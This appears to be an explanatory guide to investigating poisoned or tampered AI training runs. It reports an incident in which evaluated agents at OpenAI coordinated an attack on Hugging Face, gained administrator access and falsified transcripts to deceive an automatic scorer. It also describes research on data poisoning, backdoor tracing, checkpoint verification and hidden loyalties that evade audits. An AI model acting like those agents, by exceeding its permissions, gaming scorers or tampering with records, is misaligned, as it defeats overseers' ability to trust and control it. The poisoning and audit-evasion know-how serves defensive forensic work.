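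The colleagues also claim that the intern took part in the group chat and meetings where the team discussed each new fault, and changed the code in response. Their account resembles the anonymous posts from 2024, but the same people may have written those posts. Whether or not this happened, the possibility is a good reason to keep an investigation's findings from anyone with access to the affected systems.

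In the first ruling, the Beijing court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million yuan in damages and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Bloomberg, which reviewed the ruling, reported that the former intern must also forfeit all their wages, according to the same article. The former intern says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the wages are a separate penalty. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. The full judgment isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the court assessed the technical evidence, and there is no known court finding on the colleagues' wider claims.

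### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

Investigators had far more material after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, but the AI agents under suspicion had written most of it. These agents are models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when some found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The incident happened during evaluation rather than training, but investigators of a training run could face similar evidence.

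OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity involving identities, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

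OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days between late July and mid-August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main sources were over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

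OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, so they returned to clarify this. After their second report pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. An outside investigator who sees only the first batch of evidence may not know what is missing, especially when the company under investigation chose it.

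Even the final datasets left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, some of it on other message boards, and the investigators couldn't explain why a large number of agents stopped early on 12 July. They also had to reconstruct the timestamps, which may be slightly wrong. Small errors don't matter much for a graph of messages per hour, but they could matter a great deal in the 200-step example, where an investigator has to link a file to particular steps.

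The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The AI classifier was particularly bad at separating attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. The investigators combined the two categories in their graph, although the distinction matters in forensic work.

The human investigators made mistakes too. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Access to people who know the systems can prevent errors like this.

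The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though all the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. Redwood Research's web version of the report (2026) adds that by 13 July the agents had found no way to change entries already in their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, and they often described their plans openly in their recorded reasoning. An attacker who expects a human investigation is unlikely to leave such a record.

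The message board was on a server that OpenAI's agents used to install software, and towards the end of the period the agents gained administrator access to that server. The investigators don't report that the agents altered the messages, but this access makes agreement between the board and the transcripts weaker evidence than it would be if the agents could write to only one of them.

A record written by the party under investigation needs to be checked against an independent one. Hugging Face had such records, and its report on the attack used evidence from its own systems. Confirming OpenAI's account was outside METR and Redwood's remit, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, though they say the report notes any important removals. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of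 OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Someone who controls the training code can make it log the approved file's name while it reads another, so investigators should compare the training log with the storage server's own log. If an AI agent maintains the training run and also writes the daily report of its changes, they should compare that report with the Git server's push log and the scheduler's job records, provided that the agent can't edit those too.

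## Training data, stored copies and caches

In the 200-step example, the storage log shows that the run read 3.2 gigabytes from an unapproved file. The log doesn't show what the file contained, and the attacker has since deleted the file. But training data passes through several programs before it reaches the model, and many of them leave a copy on disk that nobody updates when the source changes.

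### From a web page to a batch

Suppose someone posts a comment on a web page, hoping to influence future language models. A crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) saves the page in an archive. An extraction program strips the menus and formatting, and filters discard duplicates, text in the wrong language and anything that looks low-quality. A tokeniser turns the remaining text into tokens, stored as numbers in large files. An indexing program then sets the order in which the data loader assembles the text into batches.

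If the site's owner deletes the comment the next day, the web page is clean but the copies aren't.

| Stage | Copy that may remain | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Archive of raw pages, often with download times | What the page contained when the crawler visited |
| Extraction and filtering | Plain text, filter scores, lists of rejected documents | Whether the document got through |
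| Tokenising | Token files, which a program can turn back into text | The text available to the run |
| Shuffling | Index files | The order of samples and, indirectly, the length of documents |
| Loading | Temporary copies on the training machines' own disks | What a particular machine read |

Finding malicious text in the first row doesn't prove that a model trained on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment gets all the way into a dataset. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with planted text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. The chance of success on a random page is therefore

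0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

This share is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset whose filters the researchers used. An investigator who finds a malicious page still has to look for it in the token files.

Searching for the exact wording may miss poisoned text, because some developers have a model rewrite documents before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

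Because the altered file in the 200-step example entered after the filters, only copies from the last stages could contain it.

### Wikipedia edits that outlive their correction

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example of a correction that doesn't reach the dataset. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site. At the time, a program copied English Wikipedia twice a month, article by article, over nearly a day. If a malicious edit was live when the program reached the article, the snapshot kept it permanently, even if a volunteer removed it a minute later.

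The researchers used 18 months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, to measure how long reversions took. About 32% took more than an hour. They also found that an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when the program would reach an article. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages, depending on the language. The calculation ignores bans and limits on rapid editing, which would probably stop anyone from poisoning that much of Wikipedia, but an attacker might need only a few articles.

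Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem and suggested holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators reverted edits. A one-day wait would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

They also had to work out when the program had copied each article, which the snapshots didn't record. The program must have copied an article between the last edit that appears in the snapshot and the first edit that is missing. It went through the articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the interval further. On average, the estimate was off by at most 27 minutes. An investigator could date a company's undocumented snapshot in the same way if the document store keeps an edit history. That history might also identify the account that made a reverted edit.

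In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported early evidence of state-adjacent propaganda in AI training data. A developer can block a propaganda site from a chatbot's web searches, but DFRLab points out that no such remedy exists for text in the training data.

### Rebuilding the cache from the source

When the source looks clean, an investigator can test whether the surviving cache came from it by rebuilding the cache and comparing the two. They start by hashing every file in a copy of the surviving cache. They then process the restored source again, using the recorded versions of the code, tokeniser and settings. They should do this on a machine the suspect can't access, and write the output to an empty directory because the software might otherwise reuse the old cache. Finally, they compare the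 hashes of the old and new files one by one. If a token file doesn't match, they can decode both versions into text to find the documents that differ.

The test can work even if the altered token file is gone, because an index depends on the data it describes. Suppose documents A, B and C have 500, 300 and 700 tokens. The indexing program joins them and cuts the result into samples of 400 tokens, so the third sample starts at token 800, the beginning of C. If someone adds 50 tokens to A, the third sample starts 250 tokens into B instead. If they restore A but forget to replace the index, an index rebuilt from the restored data won't match the old one. The mismatch shows that a document's length changed, but not what the extra text was. If the altered text has as many tokens as the original, the indexes will match.

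The label on a cache can also help investigators. In the 200-step example, the altered file had its own name, so the software may have built separate index files for it. If the label on those files contained a settings hash that matched no approved configuration, it would be worth investigating.

#### Innocent mismatches

A new tokeniser version may split some words differently, which can change almost every token file. Using more worker processes can put the same documents in a different order, and some compression tools write the current time into each file. A quality filter may give slightly different scores on a different chip, so a few borderline documents are added or dropped. The company may also have deleted documents from the source after building the cache, for example because of a copyright complaint.

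Data that a company downloads again from the web is even less likely to match. Carlini and colleagues had the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Ordinary resizing or re-encoding is enough to change an image's hash.

To help explain a mismatch, investigators can rebuild a part of the cache that nobody suspects. If that part doesn't match either, they probably have the wrong software version and should fix this before drawing conclusions. They can also hash each document separately and compare the two lists of hashes regardless of order, which removes differences caused by shuffling or file format. A handful of changed documents in an otherwise identical cache is much more suspicious than a small change in every file.

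Evidence that a domain has changed owners also helps. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions for past attacks by looking for web domains whose images had changed and which seemed to have new owners. A comparison that tolerated small visual changes found one, which belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements. Exact hashes flagged two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registrations lapse and re-encoded the images.

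They also checked LAION-400M, a larger dataset, and found up to 183 million modified images. None of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious. They couldn't compare hashes for this dataset because they had only numerical summaries of the original images.

### Tracing a known misbehaviour to the data

Sometimes investigators have the training data and an example of the model misbehaving, but don't know which part of the data is responsible. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for classifiers, which are models that assign each input a label. It starts with an input x that the model F wrongly gives the label y, and proceeds as follows:

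1. For each training example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about it. This is a rough measure of how the example shaped the weights.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make a copy of the model and train it to forget one cluster while remembering everything else. Call this copy F⁻.
4. Compare how strongly the two models make the original mistake. The cluster counts as innocent if

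 loss(F⁻(x), y) ≤ loss(F(x), y)

5. Remove the innocent cluster from the list of suspects, and repeat with what is left until no more examples can go.

The loss here measures how far the model is from giving the *wrong* answer, so a low loss means the attack works well. In one test, the loss was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 after it forgot an innocent cluster and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one. The method examines clusters because a single poisoned example usually has too little effect to measure.

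Shan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 misclassified inputs for each combination of attack and dataset. In the table, precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
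| BadNet | ImageNet (photographs) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace (faces) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical Backdoor | Wenger Face (faces) | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware Backdoor | EMBER (software features) | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

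In the first four rows, the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned examples as well as their contents. In the others, the labels stayed the same, which makes the poison harder to separate from clean data. On CIFAR-10, the method needed about 11 rounds for Bullseye Polytope but only three for BadNet.

Other methods did worse. An older method of estimating each training example's influence had precision and recall below 69% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Spectral Signature, a poisoning defence that the researchers adapted for forensic use, had a precision of 2.1% on the malware attack.

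The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the method and tried to evade it. Disguising the poison made the attack less effective. In one series of tests, the method's precision fell from 99.5% to 95.9%, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%.

The method is much less suited to an insider who cleans up. It assumes that the attacker can alter training data but can't touch the rest of the pipeline, and that investigators have the full dataset the model trained on. In the 200-step example, they have only the restored version. If the method removes neither cluster in the first round, Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that poisoning didn't cause the mistake. The method might therefore wrongly rule out poisoning when run on the restored data, or narrow the search to examples that didn't cause the mistake.

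Even with the right data, the method identifies only examples, so investigators need trustworthy records of where each example came from to trace it to a person. The researchers also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts a misclassified input to put the blame on an innocent data supplier, and they want a person to check the result before anyone acts on it.

The amount of poisoned data also matters. In the BadNet and Trojan tests, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues backdoored a language model with 250 poisoned documents.

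### Tracing participants in shared training

In federated learning, several participants train a model together without sharing their data. A central server sends them the current model, each trains it on its own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. If one participant poisons the model, the server has no training examples to inspect.

FLForensics, a method from Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, uses the participants' updates instead. Jia and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. During training, the server saves the shared model w and every participant's update g in some of the rounds. After someone finds an input x that the model wrongly labels y, the server gives each participant i a score:

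sᵢ = − Σₜ αₜ ∇loss(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

The sum covers the saved rounds t in which the participant took part, and α is the learning rate. The score is high if the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

An honest participant can get a high score too. If the wrong answer is "cat" and most of their pictures are of cats, their updates will make the model more likely to classify any input as a cat. The server therefore calculates a second score with a random input in place of x. This participant scores high on both, but an attacker scores high mainly on the first. FLForensics groups participants with similar pairs of scores and flags the groups in which the second score is low relative to the first.

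Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on four image datasets and one collection of tweets, with 20% of participants malicious in the default setting. It classified between 95% and 100% of participants correctly. At worst, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest participants and missed 12.5% of the malicious ones. FLDetector, which is meant to detect attackers during training, classified 96% of participants correctly in its best test and none in its worst.

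The saved updates took up 15.2 gigabytes for a small image classifier with 100 participants and 150 saved rounds. Detection accuracy was still 97% with only 10 saved rounds, but it dropped when attackers were active less often. When each malicious participant attacked in a random 20% of rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of the malicious participants, although the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time.

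FLForensics can work after the poisoned data is gone, because the saved updates record its effects. But it assumes an honest server. It could help a group of hospitals find out which of them poisoned a shared model, but not if the culprit runs the server and can edit the saved updates. The person in the 200-step example is in a similar position to a culprit who runs the server.

### Attribution in language models

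Training-data attribution estimates which training examples most influenced a particular output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "fundamental open problem" for large language models. The paper's method adjusts the model towards and away from a text that the model generated, then measures which training examples the adjusted models predict better or worse than before.

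*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that uses gradients of the model's internal activity, because methods that use all the weights scale poorly to large models. The method can identify individual phrases as well as whole documents. Computation is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, supports attribution for models with billions of parameters and stores the gradients on disk, so investigators can reuse them for other outputs.

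Methods that work on image classifiers may not work on code models. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) introduces CodeTracer, which traces malicious code suggestions to examples from fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. The paper reports that clustering, the approach in *Poison Forensics*, fails on code models because attackers write backdoored code to look harmless.

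Investigators also need to work out why a high-scoring example mattered before accusing anyone, since an honest news report about a scam could influence a model's answers about that scam as much as a planted document does. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), which is about choosing training data, argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain why an example mattered.

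All of these methods need the poisoned data or some record of it. Attribution can only rank the documents it receives. If investigators supply the restored dataset from the 200-step example, they will still get a ranked list, but none of the documents on it will be poisoned. They should first look for a leftover copy of the altered file and include it among the candidates. A hash of the lost file can confirm that a recovered copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the text from it. Investigators also need some idea of what a suspicious passage says before they can test whether a checkpoint has memorised it.

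*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, explicitly allows for attackers who have deleted the poisoned data, so it tests methods for recovering a backdoor's trigger from the model.

### When only the order has changed

An attack that changes only the order of the training data defeats most of these checks. Every source document and token file still has the right hash, and there is no poisoned group for the *Poison Forensics* method to find. *Poison Forensics* excludes such attacks because they require more access to the training pipeline, which an insider may well have.

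Investigators need a record of the order in which the model saw the training examples. They can rebuild the shuffle index from the approved seed and the recorded code, then compare it with the surviving index. If the attacker changed the seed for part of the run and later changed it back, the surviving index may still contain the altered order. The random number generator state saved in a checkpoint may show the same discrepancy. A mismatch can be innocent, since a library update may change the random numbers that a seed produces.

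A matching index only shows the order that the loader was supposed to follow. If someone changed the loader to rearrange the samples after reading the index, investigators would need a log of the samples that actually went into each batch, which takes extra storage. With such a log, they can compare the two orders and check whether the batches look random. If 20% of the samples in a dataset are computer code, a random batch of 1,000 should contain about 200 of them, give or take 13. A batch with 300 would be extremely unlikely by chance.

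Without that log, the evidence is indirect. Shumailov and colleagues ordered batches by their losses because working out the most damaging order directly took too much computation. Sorting by loss might make the logged loss rise or fall for long stretches, whereas a random order would make it fluctuate irregularly. For attacks without access to the target model's internals, the researchers trained a second model alongside it to estimate the losses. On a company's own cluster, training the second model could appear in the scheduler's records as an unexplained job.

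Tampering is hardest to detect when the attacker picks a harmful seed before the run starts. The seed, the index and the batches would all match, and investigators could detect the manipulation only if the company had fixed the seed in advance by a method the attacker couldn't influence.

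## Checkpoints and final weights

If no copy of the altered file survives, investigators can look for its effects in the model. In the 200-step example, they have the final weights and the checkpoints from steps 40,000 and 41,000.

### Weight changes and loss curves

The simplest test measures how far the weights moved between one checkpoint and the next:

distance = ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

The Euclidean distance between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes it in a set of tests that an outside auditor can use to check whether a training transcript (the declared data, code, settings, seeds and checkpoints) is true. The tests also suit an internal investigation, because an attacker who restores the approved file leaves the company with a false transcript of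 its own run.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. When they trained on undeclared extra data between two checkpoints, the distance for that interval stood out from those for neighbouring intervals. This happened whether they added 50% more web text of the same kind or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The distance also jumped when they switched to a different run's checkpoints halfway through.

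Replacing data, as in the 200-step example, is harder to spot because the number of steps stays the same. Suppose that each normal step moves the weights by one unit and that the directions of different steps are unrelated. The distance after 1,000 steps is then about √1,000, or 31.6 units. If the 200 altered steps each move the weights 20% further, the distance becomes

√(800 × 1² + 200 × 1.2²) ≈ 33.0

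which is only 4% more. Real steps are not so independent, but ordinary differences between intervals could easily hide a change of this size. With checkpoints every 100 steps, as in OPEN-1B, the altered steps would fill two whole intervals, and each distance would rise by the full 20%.

Investigators can also plot the model's average loss on a validation set, text that the developer keeps out of training. The loss normally changes smoothly, so a sudden jump at one checkpoint would be suspicious. In the example, though, the model trains on approved data for 500 steps before the next checkpoint, so the loss has time to recover. A few poisoned documents might never affect it.

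The metrics log records the training loss at every step, so it offers more detail. Suppose this loss normally varies by 0.02 from step to step. The average over 200 steps then varies by about 0.02/√200, or 0.0014. If the altered file is slightly harder to predict and raises the loss by 0.01, the average will shift by about seven times its normal variation, which is easy to detect.

But the attacker may have changed only 1% of the file. If the loss on that part is 0.5 higher than usual, the average loss rises by 0.005. This would still be suspicious if investigators were already checking those steps because of the storage log. If they searched all 500 blocks of 200 steps instead, they would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a deviation that large in an honest run.

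### Checking whether the model remembers the declared data

A model usually predicts text slightly better after training on it. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a passage d at a given checkpoint as

memorisation of d = average validation loss − loss on d

The jump is then the memorisation at one checkpoint minus that at the previous one. Comparing with the validation loss corrects for the model's general improvement, and taking the jump corrects for some passages being easier than others.

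The jump is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage. That training step directly lowers the loss on the batch containing the passage, and later training on other batches gradually overwrites some of what the model learned from it.

The table applies this to the 200-step example with invented numbers.

| | Step 39,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 41,000 | Step 42,000 |
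|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average validation loss | 3.02 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Loss on approved text that the run used after step 40,000 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Memorisation of that text | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Loss on approved text that the run skipped | 3.02 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Memorisation of the skipped text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on the altered text | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
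| Memorisation of the altered text | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

At step 41,000, the jump is 0.04 for the approved text the run used, 0.05 for the altered text and zero for the text the run skipped. The altered text is harder than average, so its memorisation is always negative, but the jump still shows that the model trained on it. Investigators without the altered file can't fill in the last two rows, but they can still see that the model shows no sign of having trained on the approved text for steps 40,301 to 40,500.

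#### Skipped data

Individual passages vary a lot, so Choi and colleagues count how many have unusually small jumps. They find the value that separates the lowest 10%, say, of validation passages from the rest, then calculate

λ = (share of declared passages below that value) / (share of validation passages below it)

Any declared passages that the run skipped behave like validation text, so about 10% of them fall below the line. λ should therefore be at least as large as the share of passages skipped.

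Suppose that only 1% of the passages the run really used fall below the line. In an honest interval, λ is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. If the run skipped the approved text for 200 of 1,000 steps, λ is

(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) / 0.10 = 0.28

λ only sets an upper limit on how much the run could have skipped, so a high value doesn't prove that it skipped anything. Choi and colleagues treat a high value as a reason to rerun that stretch of training and compare the results.

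The GPT-2 experiments left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in an interval. Over 20 random seeds, λ consistently separated these cases from honest training, even though only 1% of the data was tested. λ was also calculated for Pythia, a public family of language models with a published data order. It was low, as it should be for complete data, in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but not in the one with 70 million. In the largest of these, it was still only about 0.05 with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart.

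The memorisation effect was generally clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for investigations of today's much larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests would add 1.3% to the original run's computation.

In the example, how well this works depends on how much of the file the attacker changed. If the altered file shared nothing with the approved one, the run skipped 20% of the interval's declared data, which is well within the tested range. If the attacker changed only 1% of the documents in the file, the run skipped 0.2%, which the test would almost certainly miss. Investigators who know from the storage log which steps used the altered file can test only the text for those steps, but this raises the skipped share only to 1%.

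#### Forged checkpoints and changed order

The test is good at exposing invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint, then forged the rest by averaging that checkpoint's weights with those of a final model in different proportions. They could choose proportions that made the validation loss look normal, but the forged checkpoints showed no extra memorization of the text they had supposedly just been trained on. The same was true when they forged checkpoints between the 67th and 80th of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

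Investigators can also use the jumps to check the data order. If the declared order is right, more than half of the passages it places in the interval just before a checkpoint should have a jump above the median for all training passages at that checkpoint. Investigators who test 400 of these passages should find about 200 above the median, give or take 10, if the order is wrong. A count of 260 would strongly support the declared order.

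This test helps detect attacks that change only the order of the training data, provided they move text from one interval to another. If an attacker reorders batches within the same 1,000 steps, each passage stays in the right interval and the test finds nothing.

For seeds chosen before the run, Choi and colleagues suggest calculating the seed from the hashes of all the training data, so that changing a single bit puts the data in an unrelated order. Their formula also includes a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which lets the developer train several times on one dataset. An insider who controls this number could still try many of the about 4.3 billion possible seeds and keep a harmful one.

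### Data that nobody declared

A model can correctly memorise all of its declared data and still have trained on something else. Liu and Sharma raise this objection to statistical tests of training data, and in their experiments Choi and colleagues' method couldn't reliably detect additions. Liu and Sharma were comparing that method with their own system for recording each step, but the original experiments support their finding. Even when Choi and colleagues added 50% more data to an interval, the memorisation test showed no difference. They could detect the addition only from the weight change or by rerunning the interval.

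They also say their method can't yet find small additions or backdoors. At 1,000 tokens each, the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would add only 0.05% to one interval of the GPT-2 run, one hundredth of the smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment.

#### Testing a recovered file

Investigators have a better chance if they find a leftover copy of a suspicious file and want to know whether the run used it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence a document leaves behind. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted a randomly chosen document from each pair. The institute's own run had the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so the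 researchers could compare the two models.

For new documents that the run used once, the researchers measured how much better the new model predicted each document than the institute's model did. The improvement was larger for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4% of pairs. This was too little to identify individual documents, as the main test found only 3.8% of the used documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused ones. Groups of documents were much easier to detect, and 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

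The 200 altered steps used 800 million tokens, so a recovered file should contain more than enough documents for a group test. The number needed depends on the comparison model. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs when they used the institute's finished model and 87 when they used the checkpoint from before the whole stage. The checkpoints in the example are only 1,000 steps apart, which should make the comparison closer.

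Investigators also need similar documents that the run didn't use, for comparison. In this experiment, scientific papers that neither run had used became easier to predict by 0.042 nats per token (the usual unit of loss is the nat). Training on a specific paper added only another 0.023. Most of the insertions were scientific papers, so the model probably got better at predicting papers in general. If the company finds a leftover file of medical text, a lower loss on it may only show that the run used some medical text.

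#### How long the evidence lasts

The effect of a single document faded quickly. After 1,000 to 2,000 more steps, 68% of the first measured effect remained, and after 12,000 to 16,000 steps, 19% remained. These percentages depend on the learning rate. They may also be too high, because the first measurement came several hundred steps after the insertion on average. The fading is a good reason to test the checkpoint at step 41,000 rather than the finished model.

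Repetition made papers much easier to detect. With the 1% threshold, the test found 6% of the papers that the run used once and 79% of those it used eight times, although there were only about 100 pairs at the higher repetition levels. The later training that turns the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect intact.

Some rare text stays in a model's memory much longer than average. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models can continue word for word. For passages that appeared more than five times in the data, updates from other text continually counteracted what the model had learned, so it needed the repetition to retain them. For memorised passages that appeared five times or fewer, the other updates had almost no effect on average. A rare planted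 sentence might survive for the same reason, but this explanation is tentative because they studied only 32 passages of each type and simulated the updates from saved checkpoints.

An earlier list of memorised passages was also hard to reproduce. Between 10% and 20% of the passages failed the word-for-word test, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Investigators who plan to rely on such a test should first try it on passages they know the run used.

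*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. Comparing a suspicious interval with its neighbours is therefore safer than using one threshold for the whole run.

### When only the finished model survives

The company may have kept only the last checkpoint, or the attacker may have deleted the others. Even then, the final weights contain some information about the order of the training data, because models memorize text from later in training better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

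One test starts with a random sample of training passages and the position of each in the run. It measures the probability the model assigns to each passage, and subtracts the same measurement from an unrelated model to allow for some passages being easier to predict than others. It then calculates the rank correlation between the results and the positions. If the developer shuffled the data randomly and the model does not depend on that order, the correlation will be zero apart from chance.

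The reported correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With n passages, the random error is about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore about the same size as the error with 10,000 passages, and ten times the error with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed the test to show whether one model derives from another. It worked on most of the more than 40 fine-tuned models they tried, so later training doesn't necessarily remove the evidence. They also found an apparent error in the documentation of a public model, pythia-2.8b-deduped. According to the documentation, the model trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its weights matched the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This was presumably an honest mistake, but an investigator could use the same method to show that a company's records list the wrong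 dataset.

The 200 altered steps are 0.2% of the run, so they would barely affect a correlation across all 100,000 steps. The test is better at detecting large discrepancies, such as a different seed for the whole run or a finished model that came from another run.

It may also be possible to estimate when a model learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six datasets in turn, each made up of questions and answers about famous people under invented names. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell whether a name not used to train it came from the first dataset or the last, with more than 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes of fine-tuning on all six datasets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

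A classifier could help date a planted fact, but investigators would need thousands of comparable facts with known dates to train it. Repeating an old dataset also made it look like the most recent one. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave the order of pretraining data to future work.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

Investigators can also look directly for bad behaviour, without working out what the model trained on. For practice at this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

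The agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of the audits when it could only chat with the suspect model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool has another model write many different openings, which the suspect model continues as plain text. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might do better.

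The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool made much less difference for models that had learned from example conversations. An investigator usually doesn't know which method an attacker used, so these percentages can't show how likely a real audit is to succeed. The score counts only whether one of ten guesses was right, so it also doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model.

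A newer method did better on some of the smaller AuditBench models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models it tested. These had passed a check that they clearly showed the behaviour when given suitable prompts. Six others failed that check, so the method may work less well on faint behaviours.

#### Secret loyalties

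In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried something closer to what a careful attacker might want. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations with such users, and almost never when the user lacked extreme views or held them about a different politician.

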